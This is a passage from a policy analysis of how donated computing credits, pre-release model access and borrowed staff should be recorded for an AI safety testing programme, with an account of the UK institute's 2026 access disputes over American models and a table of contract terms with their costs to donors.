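The review's quality will depend on what donors are required to report. A company that promised computing credits could describe a workshop and a successful pilot without revealing that most of the credits had expired. A useful report would give the hours promised, made available, used and expired, and the researchers who received them should confirm the figures. Publicity may still have only a modest effect, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

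### Recording model access and staff time

Access to a model before its release has no market price, so a dollar figure for it is mostly guesswork. It is better to record what the evaluator could do and when. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI listed several kinds of access for the evaluators it admitted in November 2026: saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with its researchers. The ledger should have a line for each kind, because an evaluator that receives the documents but not the model has received something of value but cannot run its tests.

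Counting days of access can also overstate a developer's contribution. Suppose an agreement promises 30 days with each of four models before their release, and the developer allows 30 days for two of them and 15 for each of the others. It has provided 90 of the 120 days, or 75%. But if a proper test takes 20 days, the evaluator could complete only two of the four tests.

Withholding model access can waste money, even though access itself has no price. The core of the testing programme costs $1.25 million a month. If a developer withheld a model for a month and the team had nothing else to do, the programme would waste up to that amount. The team could probably improve its methods or test an older model instead, so the loss would be smaller.

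A programme can value borrowed staff at what it would pay to hire someone with the same skills, but only for the months in which they do useful work. Suppose D lends two engineers for six months each, and both need two months of training. D recalls one of them as soon as the training ends. The programme expected eight productive months and gets four, though D can truthfully report that it provided eight of the twelve months it promised. An AI developer's engineers are worth even less to the programme because borrowed staff should not test their own employer's models.

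### Britain's access to American models

The UK institute relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, according to The New York Times. A company's consent soon proved insufficient.

On June 12 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest. American evaluators could therefore have lost access too. At a meeting in Seoul a few weeks later, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier notice from the US government of any similar action, according to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions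 unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did not explain why, but according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, it wrote in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

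A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official described such reviews as the policy for every new frontier model. But the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so either the American review of Astra was already complete or the policy was less general than the official suggested.

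The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

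Narayan's announcement is limited evidence because the only model he named was Google's, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. There is better evidence for OpenAI, because the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The date of the White House's request is also unknown, so the 18 days between Politico's report and Narayan's statement do not show how long the restriction lasted.

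The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee in September that it could still test models representing the industry's main jumps in capability. That is a reasonable defence if the purpose is to track how fast AI is advancing. Such testing does not help a government judge whether a particular model is safe to release, because results for Astra reveal little about the safeguards on Mythos.

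The episode shows that a voluntary agreement can fail even when the developer wants to keep it. Anthropic may have been willing to share Mythos 5.1, but it had much more to lose by annoying the White House than by disappointing the institute. Another contributor can replace lost cash, but only Anthropic could supply Mythos. Narayan acknowledged this weakness, telling reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

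### Contract terms and what they cost the giver

Four terms would reduce most of these risks. In the amounts below, an hour of computing is again assumed to cost D $2 to supply and to sell for $5.

| Term | What it does for the programme | What it costs D |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | The programme can hire staff and plan tests | D can no longer wait for a quiet month, which costs up to $180,000 in lost profit for each month's 60,000 hours |
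| Substitution in cash | The programme can buy the missing hours elsewhere | D pays the replacement price for every hour it fails to supply |
| No expiry before use | A late start does not destroy the credits | D supplies 240,000 hours that would have expired, at $480,000 |
| Notice before withdrawal | The programme can finish a test and save its results | D keeps the account open for another month, at $120,000 if it has spare capacity |

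The substitution clause should use the market price on the day of the default, which will probably have risen if customers are queuing for chips. Suppose the clause instead sets a price of $3.50 an hour, so that replacing the 240,000 missing hours costs $840,000. If D's chips are idle, defaulting saves it $2 an hour in running costs but it must pay the programme $3.50, so it loses $360,000. If customers are queuing, D can sell those hours for $5 each, pay the programme $3.50 and gain $360,000.

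A complete ban on expiry would worry D's finance department, because the programme could save its credits for years and then demand them all at once. A fairer rule would extend the credits by the length of any delay D causes and keep the monthly limit. In the example, a four-month extension would let the programme use the other 240,000 hours by the end of February, but those hours would still come too late for a test that it had to finish in the autumn.

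Advance notice of withdrawal is harder to promise for model access than for computing power. A developer that discovers a leak must be able to close an account within minutes, and a contract with an evaluator cannot override an export control order. The agreement can still require the developer to give a reason the same day, preserve the evaluator's results and report any government request to withhold a model as soon as the law allows. The developer may well refuse the reporting requirement because it could lose some goodwill with the US government.

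Cash is a poor substitute for a withheld model because the programme cannot buy the model from anyone else. The agreement could instead name a backup evaluator that is likely to keep its access. If a British team could not receive an American model, an American evaluator could run the British tests and send back the results. The developer would pay for the extra work, and both governments would have to allow the exchange. The British team would also have to trust people it doesn't supervise with tests it wants to keep secret. This arrangement would not have worked in June, when Anthropic shut out every customer.

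D may reasonably object that these terms turn a gift into an obligation. A company with a little spare capacity might withdraw the offer rather than ask its lawyers to negotiate. The programme should insist on the terms only for computing that its core work depends on. It can accept other computing credits as they arrive, leave them out of the budget and use them for tests that can wait.
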